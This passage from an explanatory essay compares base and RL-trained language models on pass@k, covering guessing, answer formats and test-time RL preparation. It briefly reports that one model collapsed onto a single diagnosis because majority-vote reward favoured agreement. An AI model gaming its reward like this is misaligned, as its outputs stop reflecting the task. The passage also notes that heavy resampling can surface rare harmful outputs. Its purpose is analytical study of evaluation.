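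Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@1,024 would be 64%, and its pass@8,192 over 99.9%. A language model doesn't guess this evenly, but the calculation shows that even a very high pass@k on such problems can be weak evidence that the model can solve them.

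Guessing could also help the original model more than the trained one. Wu and colleagues found in every comparison they ran that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's final answers on fewer options, so a trained model may try fewer different wrong answers. They also warn that at large k, even a few wrongly accepted answers can affect the results. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 samples and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. A few guesses could explain this gap of three problems.

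Yue and colleagues took more precautions against guessing. Besides the hand checks of the base model described earlier, they checked the trained model's reasoning and found at least one sound solution for 23 of 25 hard GSM8K problems and four of six hard AIME problems. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 followed a similar pattern. Their programming results also suggest an advantage for the base models, and passing a full set of unit tests by luck is very hard. Guessing therefore probably inflates the base models' advantage in maths but is unlikely to explain all of it.

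### Unfamiliar formats

A pretrained model can score badly because of how it formats its answers, as some of the earlier GSM8K results suggested. This mostly affects pass@1, since a base model that rarely uses the right format will usually do so at least once in several hundred attempts. Comparing single attempts can therefore overstate what training achieved.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to make every model equally familiar with the task before testing it. They first trained each model with reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, which mainly taught it the format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding responses that agreed with the majority of the model's answers.

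Before this preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 0.6% when evaluated directly and 40.5% after preparation, while the version trained for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

Wang and Heckel found similar effects outside mathematics. On a benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from hospital records, Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and the post-trained MedGemma-3-4B-it's rose from 69.4% to 86%. The models can't have learned the correct diagnoses from the majority vote, because it contained no information about them beyond the models' own answers.

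Direct evaluation can therefore understate a base model by tens of points. But the preparation does more than teach a format, because it changes the weights by rewarding the majority answer. This is a form of sharpening, so some of the base model's improvement probably comes from giving its most common answer more often. Some of the original 27-point gap may also come from differences in testing, since the scores before preparation came from other papers. The results support the view that the base models could achieve much of the reported gain with little preparation, but they don't show that the trained models reason no better.

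Both halves of this account had exceptions. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after preparation, which again suggests that a teacher can add something. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the medical benchmark, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the majority vote rewarded answers that agreed.

### Searching the original or the trained model

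Most of these results are encouraging for someone with a reliable verifier, because the original model can usually find the same solutions as a trained model if it draws more samples. In the graph-colouring example, if the original model had a 12% chance of solving every problem, about 25 samples per problem would match the 96% that the trained model achieves with one attempt. In practice, the chance varies between problems, and the original model needed many more samples for the hardest ones.

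The trained model is usually the better one to search when the budget allows only a few samples, but the base model may solve more problems when there are hundreds or thousands of samples and a verifier to pick out the rare correct answers.

Plain sampling is also only one kind of search. Thousands of independent samples failed to solve the 48 questions that ProRL gained, but this does not show that step-by-step checking or feedback would have failed too. Training still has its own advantages, as the results of Mittal and colleagues and of TTT-Discover showed.

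None of these comparisons tests honesty, harmlessness or other conduct, and comparable tests appear to be scarce. Pass@k would be a poor measure of most conduct because it counts one success in k attempts as enough. That is reasonable for a proof that someone can check, but a model that tells the truth once in 256 answers isn't honest. It would be more useful to compare how often each model misbehaves and how bad the worst of k responses is. If safety training reduces a harmful behaviour from one response in ten to one in 10,000, users are much safer, but an attacker who can draw 30,000 samples will probably still find it.
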